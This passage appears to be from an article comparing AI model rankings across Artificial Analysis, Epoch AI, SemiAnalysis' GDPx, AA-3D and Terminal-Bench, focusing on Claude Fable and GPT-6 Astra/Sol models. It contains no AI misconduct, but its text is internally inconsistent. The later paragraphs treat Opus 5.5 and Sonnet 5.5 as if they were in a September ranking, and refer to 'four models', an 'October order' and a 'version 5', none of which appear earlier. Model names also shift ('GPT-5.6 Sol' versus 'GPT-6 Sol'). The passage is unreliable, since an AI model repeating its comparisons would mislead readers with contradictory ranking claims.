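Artificial Analysis' own Coding Agent Index runs models in their developers' programs: Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Muse Code for Meta's. It therefore ranks combinations of model and harness, which is closer to what a programmer buys. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Three models from early September show how far these rankings agreed:

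| Ranking | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | 61 |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 47 |
| Coding Agent Index, 3 September | 70 | 67 | 65 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 164 | 166 | 162 |
| Epoch AI, software engineering only | 167 | 164 | – |

The scales differ, so only the order can be compared. None of the rankings put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Astra. They disagreed about Fable 5.1 and Astra: Fable led in three rows and Astra in one, and the two were level in the other. (Fable's three-point lead on the Coding Agent Index didn't last: by 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had the two tied there as well, with Astra at about 60% of the cost.)

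The tests seem to disagree mostly because they cover different subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics scale. The Intelligence Index has no test devoted to mathematics, so this strength added little to Astra's score there.

Astra and GPT-6 Sol were in the same order on the Coding Agent Index as on the Intelligence Index, with the same five-point gap. GPT-6.1 Sol did better on the coding index, where at xhigh effort it scored a point above Astra for less than 15% of the cost.

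The two indices diverged in November. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on the Intelligence Index and none on the Coding Agent Index. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the Intelligence Index but lost three on the Coding Agent Index, mainly because it left out key facts more often when answering questions about code. A programmer who switched to either model because of its Intelligence Index score might therefore have seen no improvement.

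Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, came to a similar view of the new GPT-6.2 Astra in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They ranked it first overall but called it bad at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. They picked fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and think it is a mistake to follow each sector's share of the economy, as tests such as GDPval do. They found Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon much improved but overrated.

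That reverses the first two places on the Intelligence Index, where Fable 5.2 was ahead. Which two models lead is less in doubt than their order, because the same two also led Epoch AI's index.

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-3D, a test in which models build interactive 3D scenes and people judge the results. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) lists Sonnet 5.5 at 1,204 and Opus 5.5 at 1,202 on 10 November, over 55 tasks. With a two-point lead, Sonnet would win 50.3% of comparisons, and its margin of error was 28 points either way. A week later GPT-6.2 Astra led the test with 1,318, and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1,259, was clearly ahead of both Claude 5.5 models.

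Vals AI's runs of the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 are the closest outside check on the September order because they include three of the four models in one harness. Opus 5.5 was just ahead of Astra, and Sonnet 5.5 was more than four percentage points behind both. This matches the October order, but one test isn't strong evidence.

Opus 5.5's September place is therefore the best supported, at least against the other three models. It stayed narrowly ahead of Astra on version 5 and on Vals AI's test, while Sonnet's lead over Astra did not carry over.

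A high rank is also weak evidence that a model is good enough for a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two at the top of its index.
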